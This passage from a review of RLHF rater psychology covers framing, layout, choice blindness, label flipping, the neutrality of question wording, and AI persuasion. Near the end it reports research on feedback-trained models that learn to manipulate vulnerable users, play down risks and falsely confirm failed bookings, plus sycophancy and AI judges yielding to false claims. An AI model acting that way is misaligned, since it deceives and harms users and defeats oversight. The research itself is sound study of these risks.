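The two formats produced different results for 59% of the pairs. Most of these differences involved a tie in only one format, which a seven-point scale easily produces. In 14% of all pairs, one response had the higher score but the other won the comparison. These reversals make up about a third of the pairs for which both formats produced a winner.

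Ordinary disagreement between people may account for much of this. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one person's comparison matched the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the scores and comparisons in the table agree 63% of the time, so the two formats disagreed about as much as people using a single format did. These figures are only roughly comparable because they may combine different numbers of people's answers. But format seems to have some effect of its own. When the AI system GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both kinds of answer, its scores and comparisons favored opposite responses in 9% of pairs.

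The format also affected how two systems compared. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. People judged the results against responses from an older OpenAI model. When they compared responses directly, the reward model trained on scores raised Alpaca's win rate by 5.3 points and the one trained on comparisons by 11.2. When they scored responses instead, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points, respectively. Changing the format therefore removed a lead of about six points, but it did not clearly reverse the order, because a difference of 0.7 points on 553 test instructions could easily be chance.

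### Teaching people to answer in a particular way

Reward learning assumes a formula for how people turn their values into choices. Researchers usually try to improve the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make people's choices fit the formula.

Participants learned a driving game in which each move normally loses a point, a coin earns one, reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. They then compared pairs of short drives. They could do this by partial return, the points collected during the drive, or by regret, which measures how far the driving falls short of the best possible play. Suppose one drive picks up a coin but ends four moves further from the destination than the other. It is a point ahead on partial return, but the extra moves will lose four points, so it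 is three points worse on regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways of moving people towards one standard or the other, each time against a control group.

| What changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen showed each drive's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| People learned to calculate and apply the standard | 10 | Clear | Clear |
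| People learned it in one game and then judged another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Only the question changed | 9 | Small | Not significant |

In the last experiment, the control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while the others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a follow-up that added random teleportation to the game, a question meant to move people towards a third standard moved them significantly towards regret instead. Designers can therefore change answers without being able to predict the direction of the change.

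Wording could still matter a lot in RLHF, despite its weak effect in these experiments. The researchers had already taught participants what each outcome was worth, so the question could affect how people applied those values but had little chance to affect the values themselves. The samples were also very small. In the first wording experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded the data of 33 of the 60 participants because they failed checks of attention or understanding.

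Shaping people's answers can improve the data. Showing the relevant number on the screen usually made reward functions learned from the answers more likely to produce near-optimal driving. But that improvement can be judged against the game's correct score, and there is no such score for questions about tone or political neutrality. If a developer has trained raters to follow a formula, answers that fit it are no evidence that the raters would judge that way without the training.

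Commercial rating tasks also involve training, usually through written guidelines. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that RLHF is partly survey research and partly content moderation. Developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements. After examining OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards, D'Alonzo and colleagues concluded that RLHF falls short of survey standards, including on whether questions measure what they are meant to and which population the raters represent. On this account, a guideline that defines "harmless" partly determines the result of the vote in advance.

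An exercise can change people's ratings even when it doesn't tell them what standard to apply. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people rated the harmfulness of content in a task designed to draw on their lived experience, and 44 did an ordinary version. The average harm rating was 3.12 in the first group and 2.78 in the second. Ratings also varied more in the first group, so the exercise did not simply push everyone towards one view. The first group's sessions typically lasted seven or eight minutes longer, and the extra time and effort may explain some of the difference.

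### Layout and order

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested how the layout of a labelling task affects the labels people give. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task that involved labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All five versions used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions.

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
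|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | **26.8%** | **51.6%** |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | **33.5%** | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | **59.0%** |

Raters used each label least often when both appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common because it takes the fewest clicks. It also lets a rater tick one box and move on without really considering the other.

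The order of the questions affected how often people used each label. When people went through all their tweets once for each label, they used a label less in the second round than other people did in the first. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as the cause. When both questions about a tweet came one after the other, raters used the hate speech label less if it came second, while the share of tweets they called offensive hardly changed. Fatigue is a poor explanation for this result, but someone who has just called a tweet offensive may feel less need to call it hateful as well. Kern and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues in which the drop was larger, from 46.6% of tweets labelled as hate speech when that question came first to 39.3% when it came second.

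Earlier items can also affect how raters judge later ones. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next text seemed more objective than it otherwise would have. This is one person's impression, although the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech. Showing each rater the items in a different random order stops such effects from favouring the same items every time.

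Kern and colleagues then trained classifiers on the labels from each layout. The classifiers made somewhat different predictions, and their accuracy on offensive language varied by about three points. But each classifier did no better on new labels from its own layout than on labels from the others, so the layout's effect on the trained models was fairly modest. Only one group of people used each layout, so it is also hard to tell how much of the difference in predictions comes from the layout and how much from the people.

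Kern and colleagues offer two readings of the results. The first is that each tweet has one correct label, and the effects of layout are noise. The second is that the labels from different layouts are equally valid, so a researcher who changes the layout also changes what is being measured. The experiment cannot show which reading is correct, and only the second supports the argument from construction.

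### Knowing that the answers will train an AI

People may also answer differently because they know what their answers are for. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, neither player gets anything. In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6. About half knew that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

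That group rejected more offers of $3 or less, but the two groups treated higher offers alike. Participants received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them 15 cents, and only if the computer picked that round. A second experiment found the same behaviour when only other people would meet the AI, so the prospect of better offers for the participants themselves does not fully explain it.

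The change can last after the task ends. Treiman, Ho and Kool's *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reports five experiments in which people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers when they played again, even though they knew their choices no longer trained anything. Being asked for feedback seems to have changed their later behavior, contrary to the fixed-input assumption.

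Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, looked for strategic behaviour. Some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. Accepting low offers would have earned them more immediately, and more later by teaching the AI to accept low offers too. They still rejected unfair offers, which suggests they relied more on intuition than on calculation.

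The motive remains unclear. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a WashU news article, Kool suggested that the task may simply have brought out an existing tendency to reject unfair offers. In the first experiment, only the training group saw a picture of a webcam beside each offer, so some people in that group may have behaved more fairly because they felt watched.

The change is not necessarily a distortion. Someone may accept $2 for herself and still want AI systems to propose fair splits. In the ordinary game she is deciding what she will put up with, but as a trainer she may be choosing the standard she thinks an AI should follow. Her choice as a trainer could well be the better one to count in a vote on how AI systems should behave. But a developer who combines paid raters' comparisons with ratings that users click during ordinary conversations may be adding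 up answers to two different questions.

### Choices swapped without the rater noticing

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the choice blindness experiment from photographs to AI responses. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short responses from a public dataset. After half of the choices, they saw one response labeled as their choice and explained why it was better. For each person, four of these ten responses were ones they had rejected.

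Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. The objections came from 11 people. One participant had chosen an answer that referred to the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Wu used AI raters, with manual checks, to trace what each explanation referred to.

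| Explanation after a swap | Cases |
|---|---|
| Said that this was the wrong response | 18 (9%) |
| Matched the response originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Matched the swapped response | 42 (21%) |
| Too vague to match either | 71 (35.5%) |

The 91% therefore includes many people who may still have had their original choice in mind. Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly adopted the swapped response. The test for detection was also strict, because a participant who criticised the displayed response without mentioning a mix-up was counted as not noticing. Nine participants noticed the manipulation but did not object to any swap, and described it only in a questionnaire afterwards.

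An undetected swap also doesn't mean the original label was wrong, because a developer would normally record the participant's click, which came before the swap. That click may have expressed a real preference that the participant later forgot or did not bother to defend. But participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so many of these pairs may have been too close for anyone to care much about. Still, as with the photographs, a rater's explanation can't confirm that the recorded choice was the one they meant to make.

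AI judges had different weaknesses. Wu calmly but falsely told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some models relied on their own written reasoning to make the correction. When DeepSeek-R1 had given its choice without any reasoning, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Models yielded more often to open disagreement. When the experimenter stated the model's choice correctly but argued for the other response, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Newer models have since replaced those Wu tested and may behave differently.

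### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model, by reversing a random share of the 160,800 human comparisons in the training data. The measure was the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in a set of test pairs. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, while it took 32.6% to halve it for a model with 2 billion.

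Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model agrees with the human label, changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 2.5 points with 20% flipped.

Some of this follows from arithmetic. If a share p of raters prefers A to B and a share s of the labels is flipped at random, the recorded share for A is

p′ = 0.5 + (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5).

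With p at 0.9 and s at 0.163, 77% of the recorded labels favor A. The score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks from 2.2 to 1.2, but A still scores higher. With enough data, random flips don't change which response wins unless they affect at least half of the labels. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a smaller gap need not affect it.

Changes in individual verdicts are better evidence that accuracy can hide a problem. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's verdicts differed from those of the version trained on the original labels on 11.3% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, which implies that about 6.1% of verdicts went from matching the human label to contradicting it and about 5.2% went the other way. Training twice on the same labels would also change some verdicts, so the flipped labels did not cause all of these changes.

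Wu next used the reward models to select the best of up to 64 responses, and scored the selections with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selecting shrank as more labels were flipped and inevitably disappeared at 50%, because labels flipped half the time contain no information. The reward model trained on those labels still tended to give longer responses higher scores, so training on non-attitudes could produce a system with a definite style that nobody had asked for.

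The smaller model reversed 40% of its verdicts when Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, but only 23% when Wu flipped the 30% with the largest. This is relevant because people waver most over close pairs, as the kidney study found. However, Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas someone who answers a close question at random gives the opposite answer only about half the time. Wu's claim that choice blindness is strongest for close pairs rests on the AI judges. In the original study, people were no better at noticing swaps between very different faces than between similar ones.

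Wu flipped the labels deliberately, so these results don't measure how many labels in real feedback data are wrong. The 14% reversal rate between scores and comparisons is not good evidence that ordinary data is close to the 16.3% flip rate that halved the smaller model's margin. Many of those reversals may come from differences between people, and the original labels in Wu's experiment already contained errors. Random flips also imitate format effects poorly, because format can push many raters the same way.

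Serious errors in feedback data can go unnoticed. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used feedback dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data manually, months after the dataset was released.

Statistical tests can detect flipped labels much earlier, but the ones Wu tried need either several trained models or a set of labels known to be clean. A developer can test for format effects without clean labels by randomly splitting raters between two formats, as described above for wordings. The developer then trains a reward model on each group's answers and counts how often the two models score different responses higher. A third model, trained on answers from another group using the first format, would show how much disagreement to expect from a change of raters alone.

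## Whether any way of asking can be neutral

A developer who finds that two formats produce different winners still has to use one of them. Kanwal and Tran conclude from the research on constructed preferences that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral. The argument from construction was that, where people had no ranking before they were asked, there is no independent standard for which answer is right, so whoever picks the way of asking helps decide the result. The neutrality argument is that developers also cannot avoid this role, because they have to ask in some way.

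### The cafeteria argument

The reasoning comes from a dispute about public policy. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, describe a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of the foods they reach first. She could arrange the food to make customers better off, arrange it at random, arrange it to make them as obese as possible, or give them what they would choose on their own. The last option may be impossible, although it sounds the most respectful. If customers' choices depend on the arrangement, there may be nothing they would choose on their own. Thaler and Sunstein later called the design of such settings choice architecture.

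Sunstein and Thaler cite a study in which initial enrolment in a retirement savings plan rose from 49% to 86% when workers were enrolled unless they opted out, instead of having to opt in. They argue that requiring every worker to choose would also influence the result, since it produces more enrolment than an opt-in plan and less than an opt-out plan, and that some workers would resent having to choose. A rating form with no button for "no preference" is the same kind of arrangement, because it requires every rater to choose.

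Their argument applies only within the range of options that people do not firmly rank. Most people would refuse to save 99% of their income, however the employer presented the choice, so that option falls outside the range. How wide the range is for AI behaviour is an empirical question.

### When a question is plainly bad

The most doubtful step is the claim that nothing independent shows which answer is right. A way of asking can be bad even if none is neutral. If a developer gives raters ten seconds to compare two long replies, or misdescribes one of the replies, we have good reason to reject the raters' answers without knowing what they really wanted.

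It is harder to say in general what makes a question bad. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) points out that calling a choice flawed requires a standard of correctness. If people have no stable ranking of their options, the preferences they would have without their errors cannot provide that standard.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) use a standard that needs no such ranking, which is to disregard a choice if the chooser misperceived the options. Suppose someone chooses x when he hears the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, his choice of x is the better guide. American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, and we don't infer from this that they want to be hit by a car.

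A short test can often show whether raters understood the options, so a developer can identify some distorted answers without already knowing the true ranking. But several ways of asking may pass this test. Both descriptions in the disease problem are accurate, for example, yet they produced opposite majorities. The step therefore holds only in a weaker form, which is that there is no independent basis for selecting one answer from those people give when they understand the options. The designer can then choose only among acceptable questions, but that choice can still change the winner.

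### Deliberate and unintended influence

Many critics accept that some influence is unavoidable but deny that this excuses deliberate influence. A critic writing for Cato Unbound objected that presenting paternalism as inevitable itself frames the issue. Hausman and Welch, quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, argue that someone who deliberately shapes a choice imposes her will on the chooser, even if the choice would otherwise have been just as flawed.

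In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) agree that Sunstein and Thaler overstate what is inevitable, since the cafeteria director can avoid paternalism, for instance by arranging the food at random. But they argue that the difference between deliberate and unintended influence matters less when designers can predict the effects of every arrangement.

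In their example, Carolyn manages a school cafeteria and knows roughly what customers will take under any layout, including the existing one. She is therefore as accountable for leaving the food where it is as for moving the fruit. Bill knows the effect of only one layout. A customer can fairly complain if Bill tries that layout, because he could have refrained.

A developer who has randomly assigned raters to different wordings is in Carolyn's position. She knows which response each wording favours, so even keeping the old wording means choosing a result. She could have avoided knowing by never running the test, but that is a poor excuse when the test is easy to run. Ivanković and Moles add that their argument does not settle which way an arrangement should steer people. A developer therefore can't justify her wording just by pointing out that she had to pick one.

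The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell objected that people can overcome such influences, since asking them for reasons can weaken framing effects. Ivanković and Moles reply that attention is limited. After several days, a student may stop noticing posters about how the cafeteria influences him. Raters who judge hundreds of pairs have the same problem. Asking for reasons is not neutral either, because people who look for a defensible reason tend to give the most prominent feature more weight.

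*Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (Sunstein, 2015) defends nudges, which steer people without removing any option, on the ground that people remain free to choose otherwise. Rating tasks lack this safeguard, which cafeterias have. A rater can resist the wording of a question, but the people who later use the system never saw that wording and may have no way to opt out of its effects.

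### Rankings that hold in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel mainly propose keeping only the comparisons that hold however the question is asked. They define a frame as any feature of the situation that may affect a choice but that someone deciding on the person's behalf should ignore. To identify frames, they suggest asking whether the feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice. A car's colour would stay the same, but the time when the buyer decided would not, so only the timing is part of the frame. For raters, the length of a response is part of the option because users will experience it, while the wording of the instructions is part of the frame.

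Option x ranks above option y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any frame. If the person chooses x over y in some frames and y over x in others, neither option ranks above the other. Bernheim and Rangel treat the choices themselves as guidance, rather than as evidence of a hidden ranking, so the rule can still be used if people construct their preferences.

They prove that P\* never forms a cycle if we know what the person would choose from every set of options. It also ranks as many pairs as possible without ranking any option above one that she chose from the same set. If she has a consistent ranking within each frame, the rule amounts to treating each frame as a voter and requiring unanimity.

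Suppose a developer writes three versions of the instructions, identical except for the example of a bad reply at the top. A rater gives these rankings:

| Opening example | Ranking |
|---|---|
| A factual error | A over B over C |
| A rude remark | A over C over B |
| A long-winded answer | C over A over B |

The rater prefers A to B in every frame, so the ranking places A above B. The order of B and C depends on the frame, as does the order of A and C, so the ranking leaves both pairs unordered. This incomplete ranking rules out B as the rater's best option but does not determine whether A or C is best.

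Suppose 40 of 100 raters answer this way. In every frame, another 35 rank B over C over A, and the remaining 25 rank C over B over A. The table shows each response's Borda score, which is its average share of wins. In the last column, the developer counts a comparison as a tie unless it holds in every frame.

| | Factual error | Rude remark | Long-winded answer | Robust comparisons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
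| Score of A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Score of B | **0.675** | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.575 |
| Score of C | 0.425 | **0.625** | **0.825** | **0.625** |

A loses to both B and C in every frame, so the vote rules A out whichever example the developer uses. The choice between B and C depends on the voting rule. With missing comparisons counted as ties, C has the highest Borda score, but B wins under the Copeland rule because it beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 55 to 45. The developer no longer has to choose a frame but does have to choose a voting rule.

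The result also depends on which frames are included. Adding a frame can only remove comparisons, so one confusing frame can eliminate a comparison that holds in all the others. Bernheim and Rangel warn that choices might offer almost no guidance if every conceivable frame counted. Dropping frames that people misunderstood helps, but a developer who can drop frames freely can also bring back whichever comparisons suit her. The rule works best where framing effects are small, since Bernheim and Rangel prove that it then gives nearly the same results as ordinary preferences.

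### Randomising, reporting and letting raters choose

The developer could instead assign each rater one of the three examples at random. C would then win with an average score of 0.625, against 0.54 for B and 0.33 for A. But if she added two more examples that open with a factual error and have the same effect as the existing one, B would win with 0.595 to C's 0.545. Randomising stops a developer from choosing a single example for the result it gives, but whoever writes the list of examples can still influence the average.

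Ivanković and Moles raise a similar problem for cafeterias. A truly random layout might harm some customers. If the manager first rules out the harmful layouts, she is designing the choice again.

Another remedy is to publish the results for every frame. Bernheim and Rangel similarly recommend checking whether a conclusion changes when disputed frames are left out. These results would show readers that A loses in every frame, while the winner between B and C depends on the frame. The developer would still not know which of the two to train the system on.

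If raters choose the format, the developer still has to present that choice in some format. Bernheim and Rangel treat a choice between frames as another choice, made in a frame of its own. That choice can settle the matter only if someone decides that it outranks the choices it overrules. Raters could vote on that too, but the same question arises about each further vote, with no logical stopping point, and the votes may contradict one another. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) adds that designers who let people pick the method would still influence the results by setting the default. Raters may have more reason to accept a procedure they helped to choose, but their consent does not make it neutral.

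### Decisions that come before any vote

Baum's own argument is broader and would apply even if everyone had fixed preferences. Designers who want an AI system to follow society's values must decide whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). No vote can make these decisions from scratch, because a vote on who may vote already needs an electorate. Women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to grant it. Baum argues that, for the same reason, designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI.

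Baum's main example of measurement is how much people care about the future. A review of 41 studies found yearly discount rates from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a loss ten years from now counts nearly twice as much as the same loss today, while at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Some of the variation comes from what people were asked to value, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to the method. He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that asked how she thinks she should drive would save energy. Either method could reasonably be said to measure her true view.

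Baum is right that designers who use social choice must still make ethical decisions, but they need not make them alone or arbitrarily. Laws and public bodies determine who may vote in national elections, and people can challenge those rules even though no neutral vote produced them.

Developers may not notice that they are making these decisions. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, by Kevin Baum (not Seth Baum) and Slavkovik, argues that alignment methods tend to combine different people's values, often only implicitly. In RLHF, developers decide whose values count (standing) when they hire raters, how those values are measured when they write the rating form, and how they are aggregated when they fit the reward model.

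### Choosing a question for its answer

These decisions also create opportunities for abuse. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) defines manipulation as any action that changes the combined values in a direction the actor prefers. The definition covers ethics teaching as well as propaganda, so manipulation in this sense is not always wrong. Designers can give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or group people the way politicians gerrymander electoral districts. Outsiders can hack the system, pressure its designers, or change what people value.

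Designers can bias a result without asking a loaded question, and this abuse is the hardest to detect. Baum describes designers who look through the defensible options, judge which one is likely to produce the result they want, and adopt it. In the case above, a developer who wants B to win can open the instructions with the example of a factual error. An outsider who reads the instructions will find nothing wrong, but the developer's choice of example decides how 40 raters rank B against C, which gives her as much influence on that question as 40 voters.

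A designer's motives matter more in a vote than in a cafeteria. Ivanković and Moles hold that when an arrangement's effects are predictable, whether it is permissible depends on what it promotes, not on whether someone designed it for that purpose. But one reason to hold a vote is to keep developers' own preferences from deciding the matter. Baum quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that programmers do not deserve "a vote larger than anyone else". A developer who picks a question for the answer they expect it to produce takes a larger vote, even if the question is fair.

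Baum argues that the standard for judging manipulation cannot come from the vote, because manipulation changes the vote's result. In his most extreme case, only living people have standing, and someone kills those with opposing views. The votes are still counted correctly under the rules, so the objection has to rest on the law or an ethical principle. Baum suggests that designers could use such a principle to limit what the vote may decide.

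### What responsibility requires

Kanwal and Tran hold that designers are responsible for how they structure interactions as well as for the outcomes. Their model separates that structure from the actions the system learns. This helps researchers trace a change in people's preferences to one or the other, so a developer cannot blame the training process for an effect of the instructions she wrote.

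This responsibility suggests that a developer running a rating task should settle the wordings, the test of understanding and the voting rule before seeing any results, so that she cannot pick them for their effect on the answers. She should ask people who disagree about the issue to draft the wordings, and assign each rater one at random. She should also publish the result for every wording, including any she discarded, and explain why she discarded it.

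If the same response wins under every wording, the developer can reasonably attribute the result to the raters. If the winner changes with the wording, she should not present any one winner as their choice. In the example, she could report that the raters rejected A and that she chose between B and C herself, and give her reasons. She could also let users choose between B and C, but one response would probably have to be the default, and the savings plans show how much a default can matter.

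Publication lets outsiders check these decisions but not change them. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* describes critics' fear that nudging gives governments power over citizens that neither individuals nor democratic institutions control. The same concern applies to a developer who answers to nobody for the wording of a question. An outside body with authority to reject a wording before the vote would give the public some control over it.

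## How far AI systems change what people think and want

An outside body can check the wording of a question before raters see it, but the AI systems they use may already have changed the raters' views. Carroll and colleagues proved that some training objectives reward such influence, but how much of it occurs is an empirical question.

Researchers have studied whether AI changes people's beliefs, such as whether a policy would work, and their preferences, including what they want from AI. The evidence is strong that AI can change beliefs, and there is some evidence that it can change preferences. There is hardly any evidence of changed preferences returning to developers as feedback and shaping the next system. Changes in belief still matter for voting models, because a rater who has come to believe a false claim will tend to prefer the response that repeats it, even if she values accuracy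 as much as before.

### Persuasion experiments

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant's slant affected the opinions in those users' posts, as judged by 500 other people, and their answers to a later survey. A year later, Thomas Costello and colleagues had an AI system argue with people who believed conspiracy theories. According to Tomašev and colleagues, this weakened the beliefs by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

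In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Those who talked to one version of GPT-4o moved nearly 12 points further than a control group. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

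*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. AI moved people's attitudes about five points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This limit cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

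Support for a policy counts as a preference in social choice theory, so these experiments changed preferences in that sense. But factual claims seem to have caused most of the change, so it probably came largely from changes in belief. Someone can start to support a policy because she has heard new claims about its effects, while still wanting the same things as before.

### Whether the effects last, and whether they matter

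In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The 2026 follow-up covered a longer period and included an experiment in which participants talked to an AI or a professional canvasser and could then give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

| | Just after the conversation | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on attitudes | 12.9 points | **1.9 points** |
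| Human persuaders' effect on attitudes | 7.3 points | Not detectable |
| AI's effect on donations | 21 pence | Not detectable |
| Canvassers' effect on donations | 7 pence | Not detectable |

The researchers measured attitudes again after five to ten months, and donations after about four and a half months. AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk to about a seventh of its original size, which supports the sceptical view that a single conversation has little lasting effect.

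But people talk to chatbots repeatedly. Suppose a conversation moves someone 10 points, 40% of the accumulated shift remains a month later, and she has a similar conversation every month. The shift would eventually level off at about 17 points just after each conversation and about 7 points just before the next. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, a question Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research.

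The settings were also artificial. Unlike most people who ask a chatbot for help, participants in the 2026 attitude experiments were paid to take part and typically spent 14 minutes with a partner who was trying to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that, outside an experiment, it may be hard for a persuasive system to reach people or hold their attention.

Some of this influence also informs people. Costello's participants came to believe less strongly in conspiracy theories, and some of the models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. If a rater changes her mind because she has learned something true, her vote may well be better afterwards. She has no reason to object to the change, but the fixed-input assumption still fails because her vote now depends partly on which system informed her.

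### Wanting something different from AI

The best evidence of changed preferences comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make it either warmer and more eager to form a personal bond, or colder and more formal. They then randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to different versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

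By the end, people who had used the warmer versions averaged 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale of interest in seeking AI companionship in future than people who had used the colder versions, after adjusting for where each person started. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had only one conversation. A month later, the difference between warm and cold versions was 1.3 points and not statistically significant.

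Meanwhile, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only four points more engaging by the twentieth, partly because they came to like the colder versions more. A developer who held a vote on the first day would therefore have found a much stronger preference for warmth than one who waited a month, even with the same people and systems. Helpfulness ratings did not show this pattern.

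The trial compared two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show that using AI at all makes people want companionship from it. It also measured what people said they would seek, not what they later did. But because people were assigned to an AI at random, the difference is unlikely to come from the kind of person who chooses a friendly chatbot.

People's general wishes for AI seem more stable. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues also asked the returning participants about statements they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave. By 2025, the share who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but 92% agreed that their old statement still reflected their preferences. The researchers showed them the old text, which probably encouraged agreement. Still, 47% edited it, usually slightly. These results are compatible with the companionship trial, because someone can keep the same principles while coming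 to like different replies.

A changed preference is not necessarily a worse one. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) makes a philosophical rather than empirical argument that social media algorithms often work against what users want on reflection, because they learn from clicks and viewing time. Brown also argues that these algorithms can help people understand themselves by leading them to question their identity.

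### What models learn from approval

Training AI models on people's feedback can strengthen traits that might influence those people. Kirk and colleagues trained models on feedback people gave in 2023. These models scored about half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and about 0.6 points higher for seeking a relationship with the user, than models without this training. Participants tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after the researchers controlled for reply length.

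Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer optimises harder for approval. They trained models over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models learned to encourage harmful habits, play down risks, agree with extreme political views and claim that a failed booking had gone through.

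In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users would reward the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in the conversation, and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem. Using an AI judge to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. A vote among all the users might not have revealed the problem either, since the other 98% would have had little to object to.

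Language models played the users, so these results show what training can teach a system but not how people respond to it. Much of the bad behaviour didn't require changing anyone's preferences. The vulnerable users already wanted encouragement, and the false booking confirmations worked by misleading users about the facts.

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran persuasion experiments on real people. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's mind. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. So a reward model can be trained to pick replies that influence people. Ordinary RLHF rewards approval, so it would encourage influence only where influence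 wins approval.

### Conversations outside the laboratory

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They used AI classifiers to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and to find signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

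About 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs. Signs that beliefs had actually been distorted appeared in 0.048%, or about one in 2,100, and signs of distorted actions appeared in 0.018%. The classifiers found no distorted value judgements, the category closest to changed preferences.

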